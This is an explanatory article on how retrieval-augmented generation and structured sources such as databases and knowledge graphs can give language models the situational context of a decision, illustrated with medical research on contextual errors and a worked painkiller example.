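# Retrieval and structured knowledge as ways to give AI systems the context of a decision

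## What context is, and why a correct answer can be wrong for the case

Retrieval and structured knowledge are two ways of giving a language model facts that it did not learn in training. A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and AI assistants, produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches an outside source, such as a library of documents, and adds what it finds to the model's input before the model answers. A structured source, such as a database table, a patient record or a knowledge graph, holds data in a fixed form. A knowledge graph stores facts as typed links between named things ("drug A interacts with drug B"). Both methods can make answers more accurate and more current. It is harder to say whether they can also fit an answer to the person who asked, because that may depend on facts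 that no document contains.

A model's answer draws on its training and its context window. In training, a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, using a very large body of text. What the model learns stays fixed until someone retrains it, and answering from training alone is called closed-book. The context window is the text the model can read at one time, including its instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. A model will almost never have learned in training that a particular user lives two hours from the nearest hospital, so that fact can affect the answer only if it is in the context window.

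Situational context is the set of facts about a particular case (the person, the place, the time, the means, the permissions) that change which answer or action is best, while general knowledge holds across cases. Engineers often use "context" for anything in the model's context window, which can include both. A treatment guideline pasted into the window is still general knowledge, because it holds for every patient it covers, so a window can be full of relevant text and contain no situational context. If a tenant asks how much notice to give, a model can state the usual rule, but the right answer for this tenant depends on the country, the lease and the date. Agents, which are models that take actions through tools over several steps, also need situational context. A command that deletes old files may run perfectly and still be wrong if the person who asked for it had no authority over those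 files.

### Contextual error

Medical advice can be sound in general but wrong for a particular patient. In *Contextualizing care*, Weiner (2021) uses the term "contextual error" for cases where a doctor leaves out the patient's context and the resulting plan is unlikely to achieve its aim. By context, he means the life circumstances and behaviour that bear on the plan. He describes a clinical decision as drawing on this context as well as the patient's clinical state, the research evidence and the patient's preferences. The 2001 framework for evidence-based medicine that he adapts included the other three but not context.

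His main example is a patient he calls Ms. Davis, whose diabetes was no longer under control. Her doctor increased her insulin, referred her for dietary counselling, checked her lipids and kidney function, and arranged an eye examination. The note from that visit happened to be included in a quality audit, and the care met the standard. At the next visit her blood sugar was even higher. A different doctor asked why she was having trouble and learned that her partner of 30 years had had a stroke some months before. She was looking after him, was depressed, and was not taking her medication regularly or eating well. She had never needed more insulin. The second doctor offered respite care, an antidepressant and counselling, and her diabetes began to improve.

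Context in this sense is easy to confuse with preference. Many of the medical specialists interviewed for *On paper it was a surgical success* struggled to tell the two apart. Ms. Davis may have had no objection to more insulin, in which case asking her what she wanted would not have uncovered the problem.

Li, Reis and colleagues (2025) carried the term over to AI in *One Patient, Many Contexts*. Nature Medicine published the final version in February 2026 as *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*. Li and colleagues define contextual errors as outputs that "appear plausible but miss critical patient or situational information". In one of their vignettes, a patient comes to an emergency department with severe symptoms. The patient often misses routine visits and has not followed up a referral to a cancer specialist. The obvious response is a reminder to book the appointment, but this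 recommends care the patient cannot get if they live far from the clinic, have no transport or childcare, or cannot take time off work.

Li and colleagues also say that when a question lacks context, current models fill the gap from what they learned in training. In many cases this probably produces an answer written for a typical asker, which is a problem because the answer reads as complete. Their paper argues from illustrative cases and does not document observed harm. It also uses "contextual error" broadly, to include a score that differs between patients by age, sex or race without clinical justification. The fault there is using a circumstance that should not have counted. A narrower sense, closer to Weiner's, is easier to test. It covers outputs that are sound in general but wrong for the case because the reasoning leaves out a relevant circumstance.

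### How often doctors miss context

Before holding machines to a standard, we should know how well people meet it. The best human figures come from research that sent actors to doctors. These actors, called unannounced standardized patients, visit a practice under a false identity and play a scripted patient, so that many doctors see effectively the same case. *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care* (Weiner, Schwartz, Weaver and co-workers, 2010) reports a study that used such actors to test 111 internists at 14 US practices between 2007 and 2009.

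The researchers wrote four scenarios, each in several variants. Every actor dropped two clues, one biomedical and one contextual. The variants differed in whether a doctor who followed up a clue would find a real complication. One actor played a man with worsening asthma. The biomedical complication was acid reflux. The contextual one was that he could no longer afford his inhaler, which he hinted at by mentioning how tough life had been since he lost his job. Because the researchers had written the cases, they knew what a correct plan was for each variant.

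| What the case contained | Visits with an error-free plan |
|---|---|
| No complication | 73% |
| A biomedical complication | 38% |
| A contextual complication | 22% |
| Both | 9% |

Doctors got the textbook case right about three times in four, but only about one time in five when a circumstance in the patient's life changed the answer. They followed up 51% of the contextual clues, compared with 63% of the biomedical ones. These are not error rates for ordinary practice, because every visit gave the doctor an opportunity to go wrong and there were only four scripts. The comparison between the first and third rows is more reliable than any single figure, because the scenarios and the pool of doctors were the same.

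These errors also cost money. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* (Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues, 2020) reviews about 400 of these visits and reports that internists who overlooked the contextual clues were more likely to order unnecessary tests and treatments, at a median excess cost of $231 a visit. In the asthma case, for example, Weiner says that doctors who learned about the lost job and insurance typically switched the patient to a cheaper generic drug, while those who missed it often added medication, lung function tests and a referral to a specialist.

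A finding from the same visits bears more directly on AI. Schwartz, Weiner and colleagues, in *Uncharted territory*, priced all the errors, biomedical and contextual together, at about $174,000 over 399 visits. A reviewer who had only the medical records could have identified $8,745 of that, or about 5%. The records looked fine because the treatment usually followed from the diagnosis the doctor had written down, and the diagnosis was where the mistake lay. PSNet, the patient-safety site of a US government health agency, notes that standard quality measures would have missed most of these errors. It seems likely that a test which marks a model's answers against general medical knowledge has the same blind spot. (Schwartz and Weiner own a company that offers assessments with unannounced patients, which they declare; at the time of the cost study it had brought them no income.)

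The studies above used actors, who do not get better or worse, so they could not measure whether attention to context helps patients. For *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes* (2013), Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues asked real patients at two clinics for US veterans to carry hidden recorders into their appointments with 139 trainee doctors, who had agreed to this in advance. Coders found 548 clues in 403 visits and confirmed a relevant circumstance behind 208 of them. The original problem improved in 71% of cases where the doctor's plan took account of the circumstance, compared with 46% where it did not. The people who recorded the outcomes did not know whether the plan had taken the circumstance into account. The study was observational, so some of the gap may come from doctors who were better in other ways, or from problems that were easier to solve. Still, Weiner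 reports similar findings from a later study of 4,496 recorded visits, in which one more problem improved for about every six cases where doctors adapted the plan to context.

Training in how to ask about context helps less than one would hope. In trials Weiner describes, trained medical students and junior doctors did better than untrained peers with actors playing patients in a simulation laboratory. The junior doctors lost this advantage when they saw real patients carrying hidden recorders. Regular feedback on recorded visits changed behaviour, but the share of visits in which care fits the patient's context usually levels off at 70 to 80%.

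Nearly all of this evidence comes from medicine, which has guidelines that define the standard answer, records to check, and routinely measured outcomes. Lawyers, teachers and software engineers presumably make contextual errors too, but the medical rates are a poor guide to how often.

### What a missing fact is worth

Nobody can ask about everything, and most facts about a person make no difference to most decisions. Decision theory has a measure of which ones are worth asking about. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning a fact before deciding. Let x stand for what the adviser already has, z for the missing fact, a for the action and U for the value of the result. Then the value of learning z is

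E[max over a of E(U | x, z)] − max over a of E(U | x)

The second term describes an adviser who decides now, by working out the expected value of each action given x and taking the best. The first describes an adviser who learns z before choosing. This adviser takes the best action for each possible value of z, and the outer E averages the results, weighted by how likely each value is.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Someone asks an adviser for a painkiller. Ibuprofen is worth +1 to the 98% of askers with healthy kidneys and −20 to the 2% with kidney disease. Paracetamol is worth 0.5 to everybody. If the adviser doesn't ask about kidney disease, ibuprofen averages 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−20) = 0.58 and paracetamol averages 0.5, so the adviser should recommend ibuprofen. That answer is correct given what the adviser knows, but it seriously harms two askers in a hundred. An adviser who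 learns first whether the asker has kidney disease will give ibuprofen to the 98% and paracetamol to the rest, for an average of 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. Asking can therefore raise the average by as much as 0.99 − 0.58 = 0.41, and the adviser should ask if the delay and annoyance do less harm than that.

I say "up to" in the arithmetic sense that 0.41 assumes a true answer.

If only half the people with kidney disease know they have it, and the other half say their kidneys are fine, the average is 0.785 and the value of asking falls by half, to about 0.2. The result also depends on how common the disease is. If more than roughly 2.4% of the people seeking advice have it, paracetamol becomes the better recommendation for an adviser who does not ask about it. Recommending paracetamol to everyone harms nobody, but it does not make up for the missing fact, because most people get the weaker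 option. If 5% had kidney disease, asking would be worth 0.475, more than before.

A fact has no value in this sense if the action would be the same whatever the fact turned out to be. *A qualitative evaluation of the crucial attributes of contextual Information* (Weir, Staggers and colleagues, 2015) gives an example. Whether a patient can drive may be irrelevant to the choice of a blood pressure drug, but it can matter a lot for warfarin, a blood thinner, because patients on warfarin have to travel for frequent blood tests. What counts as context depends on the decision, so nobody can list it once and attach the list to every question.

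The formula can only value a fact that the adviser has already thought of. Someone who doesn't know that kidneys matter when choosing a painkiller will never calculate the value of asking about them. An adviser needs general knowledge to know which particulars to look for.

### How context gets lost

Between the world and the answer there are five places where a relevant fact can drop out.

1. Nobody recorded it. Weir and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians often failed to assess how well patients manage everyday tasks, and often left the result out of the record when they did assess it. Better search cannot help with this, since there is nothing to find.

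2. The user knows it and does not say it. Ms. Davis could have told her first doctor about her partner's stroke. Weiner suggests that it did not occur to her, and argues that it should not have had to: patients are not responsible for knowing which symptoms a doctor needs to hear about, and the same goes for their circumstances. A person who types a question into a chatbot is in much the same position.

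3. It is on record, but the search does not bring it up. Weir and colleagues interviewed 17 clinicians at a veterans' hospital in Salt Lake City, who described contextual information as "buried" in notes. One called the search for a patient's ability to look after himself "exhausting. I just don't do it." Nurses and social workers collect most of this information, and physicians rarely read their notes. The volume is part of the problem: in one review that the authors cite, surgical patients had an average of 400 free-text documents each.

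4. It is in front of the decision-maker, who does not use it. In an early pilot with 54 clinicians, *Defining and Exposing Contextual Errors in Medical Decision Making*, every biomedical error came from a failure to elicit critical information, but 56% of the contextual errors came from a failure to incorporate it in the plan. The recordings of real visits point the same way. Of the 208 circumstances that came to light, Weiner and colleagues found that doctors left 85 out of the plan.

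5. The record is out of date or false. Clinicians in Salt Lake City wanted to know of any contextual fact when it had been true, and found this especially hard to establish. Some entries were never true. When Schwartz and colleagues compared doctors' notes with audio recordings of the visits, 18% of the items they checked were tasks that the doctor had documented and not performed, and 16% still were after the doctors had received feedback. A model that reads such a note has no way to tell from the text that the examination never took place.

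The remedies differ largely in which of these losses they address. One view is that the model needs the right documents, so the system has to find the right passages, the pieces of a document that it stores and retrieves as single units. Another is that the model needs structured facts, because a dated entry in a patient record or a typed link in a knowledge graph is harder to miss or misread than a sentence in a long note. A third is that the model should find out what it lacks by asking the user or looking it up. Li and colleagues propose models that adjust their reasoning to the setting as they answer, which fits mostly under this view. The fourth is that some context never takes the form of data, so a person who knows the case must still make the decision.

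## The view that the model needs the right documents

People who hold this view argue that without access to documents, a language model's knowledge goes out of date, is weakest on obscure subjects, and carries no record of where any particular claim came from, so they propose retrieval. Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, even argue that models with a large store of documents should replace models without one, partly because a model that can look things up does not need to hold everything in its parameters and can therefore be smaller.

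Retrieved text can be current. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) points out that editing the documents changes what the system can draw on without retraining the model. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name. They built one searchable index from Wikipedia as of December 2016 and another as of December 2018, then asked the same model about 82 political offices that had changed hands in between, with questions such as who the president of Peru is. With the index from the right year, the model named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong index, it named 12% and 4%. The answers followed the index, so an index nobody maintains will produce out-of-date answers.

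The information a model needs can also be local and private. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, a 2024 engineering post by the developer of the Claude models, gives the examples of a support chatbot that needs information about one particular business and a legal tool that needs many past cases. An organisation can keep such documents in a store it controls and delete any that it decides the model should no longer use. Asai and colleagues note that removing a document from a model's parameters is much harder.

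Traceability is the advantage that needs the most qualification. A system can show the retrieved passages next to its answer so that a reader can compare them, but the answer may not have come from those passages. Lewis and colleagues found that their model correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, presumably relying largely on what it had learned in training. Asai and colleagues concede that models often write things that the retrieved text does not support.

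These advantages are easiest to see with general knowledge, such as a policy or a guideline. The view also extends to situational context if the search finds the right documents, since a clinic letter, a lease and a list of someone's permissions are documents too.

### From a collection to a prompt

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Anthropic describes passages of up to a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words). Short passages isolate a single point but lose the text around it, while longer ones keep more of that text but take up more of the context window and dilute the point the search is meant to find.

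The system then needs a way to score passages against a question. The older way is to compare words. Its standard form, BM25, adds up a contribution from each word in the question:

score = sum over question words of IDF × f(c + 1) / (f + c(1 − b + b × L/A))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length, A is the average passage length in the collection, and c and b are constants that the engineer sets. IDF, or inverse document frequency, is high for rare words and low for common ones. The fraction limits the effect of repetition. With c at 1.2 and a passage of average length, one occurrence multiplies the IDF by 1, ten occurrences multiply it by about 1.96, and the multiplier always stays below 2.2. Keyword scoring is good at exact matches. In Anthropic's example, a user asks a technical support database about "Error code TS-999", and BM25 finds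 the page with that string, while a search by meaning might return pages about error codes in general.

Search by meaning uses embeddings. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides by their lengths as vectors, so the result lies between −1 and 1. For example, with lists of two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, while the same question and a passage at (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but the arithmetic is the same. The system embeds all the passages in advance, so when a question arrives it only has to embed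 the question and find the passages closest to it. Comparing embeddings can match a question about "heart attacks" to a passage about "myocardial infarction", even though the two terms share no words.

Lewis and colleagues found that their trained embeddings beat BM25 on most tasks, but BM25 did slightly better at checking factual claims, perhaps because such claims are full of names. Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the results by rank fusion, which gives each passage points for its position in each list. Positions are easier to combine than scores, since a BM25 score of 12 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 are on different scales.

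The system keeps only the top k passages of the merged list. Choosing k is partly guesswork. Anthropic tried 5, 10 and 20 and got the best results with 20, but warns that extra material can distract a model.

A reranker often makes the final selection. It takes the question and a passage together as one input and scores how well they fit. This is more accurate than using an embedding model, which processes each passage without the question, but it is too slow to run on a whole collection. Anthropic reranked the best 150 passages and kept 20.

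Last, the system writes the prompt. Lewis and colleagues joined each passage to the question. Today, a prompt usually contains instructions, passages labeled with their sources, and the user's question at the end.

### The formula of 2020

Lewis and colleagues wrote the whole procedure as one probability:

p(y|x) ≈ sum over top-k passages z of p(z|x) p(y|x, z)

x is the question, y is a possible answer and z is a passage. The term p(z|x) is the weight that the retriever gives to the passage. To get it, the system multiplies the embeddings of question and passage together as in the top line of the cosine, raises e to the power of the result, and scales these values so that they sum to 1. The term p(y|x, z) is the probability that the language model would write y after reading the question together with that passage. The sum is therefore a weighted average of the answers that the model would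 give after reading each passage in turn. It is an approximation because the exact version would run over all 21 million passages, nearly all of which would have a weight close to zero.

The formula also let them train the two parts together. The training questions came with correct answers, but no labels showing which passage was the right one. Training raised the probability of the correct answer, partly by giving more weight to passages that made it more likely. Only the question side of the retriever learned this way, because recomputing the passage embeddings during training would have taken a lot of computation. An earlier team had already trained the retriever on questions with labelled passages. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, joint training raised the share of exactly right answers to 44.0%, from 41.2% with a fixed retriever.

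In the formula, the model reads each passage separately, and the averaging comes afterwards. A variant in the same paper can draw on a different passage for each token, so when it writes about Hemingway, one passage can supply *The Sun Also Rises* and another *A Farewell to Arms*. Most later systems use a simpler method, putting all the passages in one prompt for a model with no special training for retrieval. This gives up the neat probability formula, but it lets the model combine facts from different passages.

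### What has changed since

Splitting a document can separate a passage from the context needed to understand it. Anthropic gives the example "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter", which names neither the company nor the quarter. In Anthropic's method, a language model reads the whole document and writes a description of each passage, typically 50 to 100 tokens long. The description might say that the passage comes from a filing on ACME Corp's second quarter of 2023. The system adds the description to the start of the passage and uses the combined text for keyword and embedding search. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced the share of relevant documents missing from the top 20 results from 5.7% to 2.9%. Adding a reranker reduced it to 1.9%.

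Those are a company's own figures for its own method, and independent results are less favorable. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund, 2026) compared several ways of storing passages from 200 Wikipedia articles and 1,585 research papers. The researchers kept the average passage length the same and scored each method from 0 to 1 by how much of the needed evidence came up early in the results. On the research papers, passages of fixed length scored 0.098, and adding written descriptions raised this to 0.114. Cutting the papers at section boundaries, without descriptions, scored 0.117, and putting the section headings in front of those passages raised this to 0.125. Using headings from other documents instead lowered the score to 0.109, so the gain came from what the headings said, not merely from the extra text. The main methods ranked in the same order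 on Wikipedia. All of the differences are small, and the researchers did not check whether they led to better answers. An earlier independent test, *Reconstructing Context* (2025), also found gains from written descriptions, which Kuehlkamp and colleagues describe as marginal.

Another approach leaves the text unchanged and changes the embedding. In late chunking, as *CRAwLeR* (2026) explains, the embedding model processes the entire document before the software divides the result into passages, so each passage's embedding reflects the text around it. *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of a sentence beginning "Its more than 3.85 million inhabitants" in an article on Berlin. If the sentence is embedded alone, the link between "Its" and Berlin is lost, but late chunking preserves some of that context.

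*Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) found that embedding passages with their surrounding text generally improves search across a collection. However, Kuehlkamp and colleagues cite evidence that it worsens search within one long document. This is likely because passages that all carry the same background are harder to tell apart. The training method in *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) should help because, according to *Calibrating Document-Local Boundaries for Contextual Chunk Retrieval* (2026), it contrasts passages from the same document with one another.

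None of these methods adds situational context. A description that identifies the company a sentence is about restores information from the surrounding document but adds nothing about the person asking. An investor deciding whether to sell and an auditor looking for fraud would get the same passage about ACME with the same description.

The other change since 2020 is that the model can write the query itself. In the original design, the system searched once, using the user's words. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* describes a newer family of methods that use "iterative or agentic loops" at question time. The model is given a search tool, writes a query, reads the results, and either answers or writes a better query. If asked which of two battles came first, it can search for each date separately, then search again if a name in the results is ambiguous.

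*Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this, because it compares a new method with two such systems. One of them, RQ-RAG, rewrites questions, splits them into parts and resolves ambiguities. It scored higher than ordinary single-search RAG on all eight test sets when used with the language model Qwen2.5-7B, but lower on five of the eight with Llama3-8B. It seems that some models have not been skilled enough at directing a search to benefit from doing so. Both models were small even for 2025, so these results are little evidence of how well the strongest systems of 2026 search.

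### Similarity and bearing on the decision

Every scoring method described so far compares a passage with a question. The painkiller case from the previous section shows what that comparison can miss. Suppose someone with kidney disease asks what they can take for back pain, and the system can search both medical guidance and the person's records. The similarity scores below are invented.

| Passage | Similarity to the question | Would it change the best answer? |
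|---|---|---|
| Dosing advice for ibuprofen | 0.82 | No |
| Exercises for back pain | 0.78 | No |
| Clinic note recording kidney disease | 0.31 | Yes |

A top-2 search returns the dosing advice and the exercises. Both are relevant, and a model that reads them will probably recommend ibuprofen at the correct dose, the one option that would seriously harm this person. No component has malfunctioned. The search misses the clinic note because the note is unlike the question and doesn't mention pain, backs or tablets. Keyword search misses it too, because the note and the question share no informative words.

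Similarity is a relation between two texts, while a fact's relevance to a decision depends on the options and how each would turn out if the fact were true. The two often go together, which is why retrieval works as well as it does for questions with a factual answer, where the helpful passage usually discusses the same thing. Similarity is a poor guide when the deciding fact belongs to a different subject, as facts about a person's life often do. Asai and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their list of obstacles. They say existing systems mostly find text that resembles the input in words or meaning, and struggle when the helpful text does not fit the usual idea of relevance.

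Raising k to 3 would catch the note in this example, but only because the example has three passages. A real collection could easily hold thousands of passages about back pain and painkillers with scores between 0.31 and 0.78, and all of them would rank above the note. A reranker might help if it has learned that kidney disease matters when choosing a painkiller, but it receives only the passages that the first search returns. One of the designs that Kuehlkamp and colleagues tested had the same problem. It first picked the most promising sections and then searched for passages inside them. On the research papers, the first step kept a section with the needed evidence only 17 to 20% of the time, and the second step could not recover what the first had missed.

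Finding the note is not always enough either. If the scores in the table are used as the retriever's scores in the 2020 formula, the three passages get weights of about 0.39, 0.38 and 0.23. If the model recommends ibuprofen with probability 0.9 after reading either of the first two passages and 0.05 after reading the note, the overall probability of recommending it is still about 0.70. The formula averages over passages, so a fact that should decide the answer is weighted only by its passage's similarity to the query. Putting all the passages in one prompt removes this particular problem, since the model can then base its answer on the note despite the other passages.

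An embedding model does not have to place texts by topic alone, however. Lewis and colleagues trained their retriever by rewarding it for passages that made the correct answer more likely, whatever the passages were about. With enough examples of painkiller questions in which a kidney note changed the correct answer, a retriever could presumably learn to place such notes close to such questions. But somebody would need to collect these examples for each kind of decision, and commonly used datasets consist mainly of questions whose answer is the same for everyone.

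### Building the query from the whole case

Defenders of retrieval can also reply that the system should search with more than the question. If it already knows that the person is 68, has kidney disease and takes a blood pressure drug, it can put all of that in the query, and guidance on painkillers for people with kidney disease will move up the list. But the single embedding of a long query must represent many things at once, so the kidney disease may get lost among the other details. Sending several short queries, each combining one fact with the question, avoids this but requires more searches and returns more results to sort through.

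This reply works best for general knowledge. Searching for the right guideline with the particulars of the case requires somebody to have them already. If the kidney disease is recorded only in the note that the search missed, nobody can put it in the query.

A model that directs its own search can sometimes avoid this problem in two steps. It might first look up the cautions for ibuprofen and find that people with kidney disease should avoid it. It can then search the person's records for kidney problems, and the clinic note, which scored 0.31 against the original question, should score high against the new query. The method depends on the model checking the cautions before it answers and having access to records that mention the kidney problem.

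### Records that go into every prompt

A cruder solution is to include the most important facts in every prompt instead of searching for them. A prescribing assistant could begin each one with the patient's allergies, current medicines and kidney function. The model would then receive the note on kidney disease even if its similarity score was low.

Anthropic recommends a version of this for small collections. If the knowledge base is under 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages, a developer can put all of it in the prompt and skip retrieval. One person's records might fit. The 400 documents of the average surgical patient mentioned earlier would fit if they averaged less than 500 tokens, a little over a page. Models with larger context windows can take more, but the warning about distracting material still applies.

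When the records do not fit in the context window, somebody has to choose which facts to include. This seems manageable for a service that makes one kind of decision, such as prescribing, where the facts that matter are fairly well known. It is harder for a general assistant, because a list of facts long enough to cover every decision would amount to the full record. Such a list would also reduce privacy, because a question about a sore throat would bring the person's whole history into the context window.

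### Choosing passages by their effect on the answer

The most direct reply is to drop similarity as the test of a good passage and measure what the passage does. Deng and colleagues propose a quantity that they call the contextual influence value:

φ(i) = v(C) − v(C without passage i)

C is the list of retrieved passages, and v measures how good the model's answer is when it reads a given list. The paper defines v so that it rises with the probability the model gives to a correct answer. A passage's influence is v when the model reads the full list minus v when it reads the list without that passage. A positive value means that the answer gets worse without the passage. The selection rule keeps the passages with positive values and drops the others, so nobody has to choose k.

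One of their examples is the question of when Toyota first came to the United States. The accepted answer is 1957. The search returned four passages:

| What the passage says | Influence value |
|---|---|
| The first Japanese vehicles in North America were five Land Cruisers in El Salvador in May 1953 | −0.19 |
| Toyota's first export to the United States began in June 1958 | −0.14 |
| Toyota entered the American market in 1957 with the Crown | 1.01 |
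| Toyota began in 1933 as a division of a loom maker | 0.00 |

The model answered "May 1953" when given all four passages and 1957 when given only the third. The first passage closely resembles the question because it is about Toyota, North America and a date, and it led the model to the wrong answer.

The method also suggests that a passage's similarity to the question is only loosely connected to its usefulness. Deng and colleagues retrieved the ten most similar passages for each question and calculated the influence of each. For Natural Questions, 78% of the passages made almost no difference to the answer, with values within 0.1 of zero on a scale from −1 to 1. Only 3.4% had values more than 0.3 from zero. Some of the passages with little influence may have been good but repeated information the model already had.

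A system in use has no correct answer to compare with the model's, and removing passages one at a time takes an extra run of the model for each. Deng and colleagues therefore calculated exact influence values on training questions with known answers, and trained a small model to predict them for new questions. Its predictions put passages in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation above 0.75. On Natural Questions with Llama3-8B, ordinary retrieval got 37.0% of answers exactly right, selection by predicted influence got 42.5%, and selection by the exact values, which no real system could use, got 45.8%. The predictor needs separate training for each type of task.

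Influence value resembles the value of information from the previous section, since both measure how much better things go with a fact than without it. But value of information is calculated before the fact is known, by averaging over what it might turn out to be, while influence value is calculated for a passage that is already there, by comparing the result with an answer that somebody has marked as correct. Influence value therefore depends heavily on which answer was marked. In the Toyota question, the passage about June 1958 describes a real event that some people would count as Toyota's arrival, but it gets a negative value because the dataset counts a different event.

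Whether the predictor would keep the clinic note also depends on which answers the training data marks as correct. If the data marked paracetamol as correct for people with kidney disease, the note would get a high positive value, and the predictor could learn to keep notes like it. If ibuprofen were the only correct answer in the data for everyone who asks about back pain, the note would get a negative value because it makes the model less likely to output ibuprofen, and the predictor would learn to discard it. The paper's eight test sets cover general knowledge, such as trivia and fact checking, and none tests answers that should change with the person asking.

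A better way of choosing among passages also doesn't change which passages the search retrieves. The selector in these experiments worked only on the ten passages that similarity search had returned, so it would never have given an influence value to a clinic note ranked fortieth.

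## The view that the model needs structured facts

A database would have handled the painkiller case easily. If the person's kidney disease is a row in a table of diagnoses, software can find it by fetching every row with that person's number, even though the entry has nothing in common with a question about back pain. People who favour structured sources point out that decisions often depend on an exact value (a kidney function result of 38), a relation (one drug interacts with another) or a rule (a refund over £500 needs a manager's approval). Text search returns such facts unreliably. Passages about limits of £500 and £5,000 probably have very similar embeddings, and the two halves of a relation may be in different documents. Totals are even harder for text search. No passage contains the number of claims an insurer settled late last year unless somebody has already written it down, but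 a database can count the claims.

Exact lookup does not guarantee that the entry is true, because a database returns a mistyped kidney test result as reliably as a correct one.

The idea is much older than language models. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system that recommended antibiotics for serious infections by applying several hundred if-then rules collected from human specialists. In a blind evaluation, specialists rated its treatment plans at least as highly as those of Stanford doctors. It never went into routine use, partly because a doctor had to type in the details of each case. In 1984, Douglas Lenat started Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense, and its staff entered millions of statements over the following decades. Both projects depended on people writing and maintaining the knowledge by hand, and both did badly on situations nobody had foreseen.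 Language models make some of this work easier because they can translate ordinary questions into queries and extract facts from text.

### Turning a question into a query

Organisations keep much of their data in tables, which programs search using a language called SQL. In text-to-SQL, a language model translates a user's question into SQL. Suppose a prescribing assistant needs the latest kidney function result for patient 4172. The system gives the model the question and the schema, which lists the tables and their columns. The model writes:

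```sql
SELECT value, taken_on
FROM lab_results
WHERE patient_id = 4172 AND test = 'eGFR'
ORDER BY taken_on DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The WHERE line keeps only this patient's results for eGFR, a standard estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood. The next line sorts them newest first, and the last line keeps only the first. The database returns, for example, a value of 38 and the date 2 September 2026. The system adds both to the context window, so the model can take the value and its age into account.

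The database runs the query exactly as written, so the risk lies in the translation. If the hospital stores the test as "GFR (estimated)", this query returns nothing, just as it would for a patient who had never had the test. Other mistakes produce a plausible number that answers a slightly different question, and the user usually sees only the number.

### Walking a knowledge graph

Each thing in a knowledge graph, such as a patient, a drug or a disease, is a node. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways of retrieving from a graph. LightRAG finds the things and relations that the question mentions, then adds everything one link away. GraphCoT has a language model choose which node or link to check at each step. FastGraphRAG uses PageRank, the method Google first used for web pages, to rank what it finds.

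The personalised form of PageRank imagines a walker who starts at one of the things the question mentions. At each step the walker either jumps back to a starting point, with probability α, or follows a random link. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there:

score(n) = α × start(n) + (1 − α) × sum over neighbours m of score(m) / links(m)

Here start(n) is the chance that a jump lands on n, and links(m) is the number of links that m has. In an invented graph with five nodes, the walker starts from the patient or from ibuprofen with equal chance, and α is 0.5. The patient has links to kidney disease and to Leeds, where they live. Ibuprofen has links to kidney disease, which makes it unsafe, and to fever, which it treats. The patient and ibuprofen score 1/3 each, kidney disease scores 1/6, and Leeds and fever score 1/12 each. Kidney disease scores higher than Leeds and fever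 because the walker can reach it from both the patient and ibuprofen. The calculation doesn't use text similarity, so this method can find the fact that similarity search missed.

A high score still means only that a node is well connected to the question. If the patient and ibuprofen both had links to the pharmacy that supplies the tablets, the pharmacy would score as high as kidney disease. A designer can use the types of the links to address this, by requiring the system to follow every "unsafe with" link from a drug and compare the results with the patient's conditions before it recommends anything. That check will catch the kidney disease every time, if somebody has entered both links.

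### Building a graph from text

Many organisations have no such graph, only documents. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, had a language model build the graph from the documents. Their system, GraphRAG, came out of Microsoft and is meant for questions about a whole collection, such as "What are the main themes in the dataset?" A top-k search handles these badly because no small set of passages contains the answer. GraphRAG prepares the collection in five steps:

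1. Software splits the documents into passages of 600 tokens.
2. A language model reads each passage, lists the people, places, organisations and other things in it, and describes how they are related.
3. Software merges things that have the same name into one node, and merges repeated relationships into one link, which gets more weight the more often the relationship occurred.
4. An algorithm called Leiden divides the graph into communities, which are clusters of closely connected nodes. It then divides each community into smaller ones until it can go no further.
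5. The language model writes a summary of every community. Where a large community has too much material for the context window, the model works partly from the summaries of the smaller communities inside it.

To answer a question, the system shuffles the summaries and divides them into batches. The model writes a partial answer from each batch and rates its helpfulness from 0 to 100. The system drops any answer rated 0, and the model combines the most helpful of the rest into a final answer.

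A graph built this way is only as reliable as the model's reading of the text. Edge and colleagues explain the second step with a passage reporting that Quantum Systems acquired the chipmaker NeoChip in 2016 and that NeoChip's shares have just begun trading. The extracted relationship is that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip "from 2016 until NeoChip became publicly traded". The passage does not report that the ownership ended, and a parent company often keeps a large stake when it floats a subsidiary. Edge and colleagues acknowledge that extracted relationships may not be explicit in the text, but an inferred relationship looks the same in the graph as a stated one.

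"From Local to Global" compared GraphRAG with ordinary embedding search on podcast transcripts and news articles, using 125 questions for each collection and a language model as the judge. Methods that covered the whole collection won 72 to 83% of the comparisons on comprehensiveness. Ordinary search gave more direct answers.

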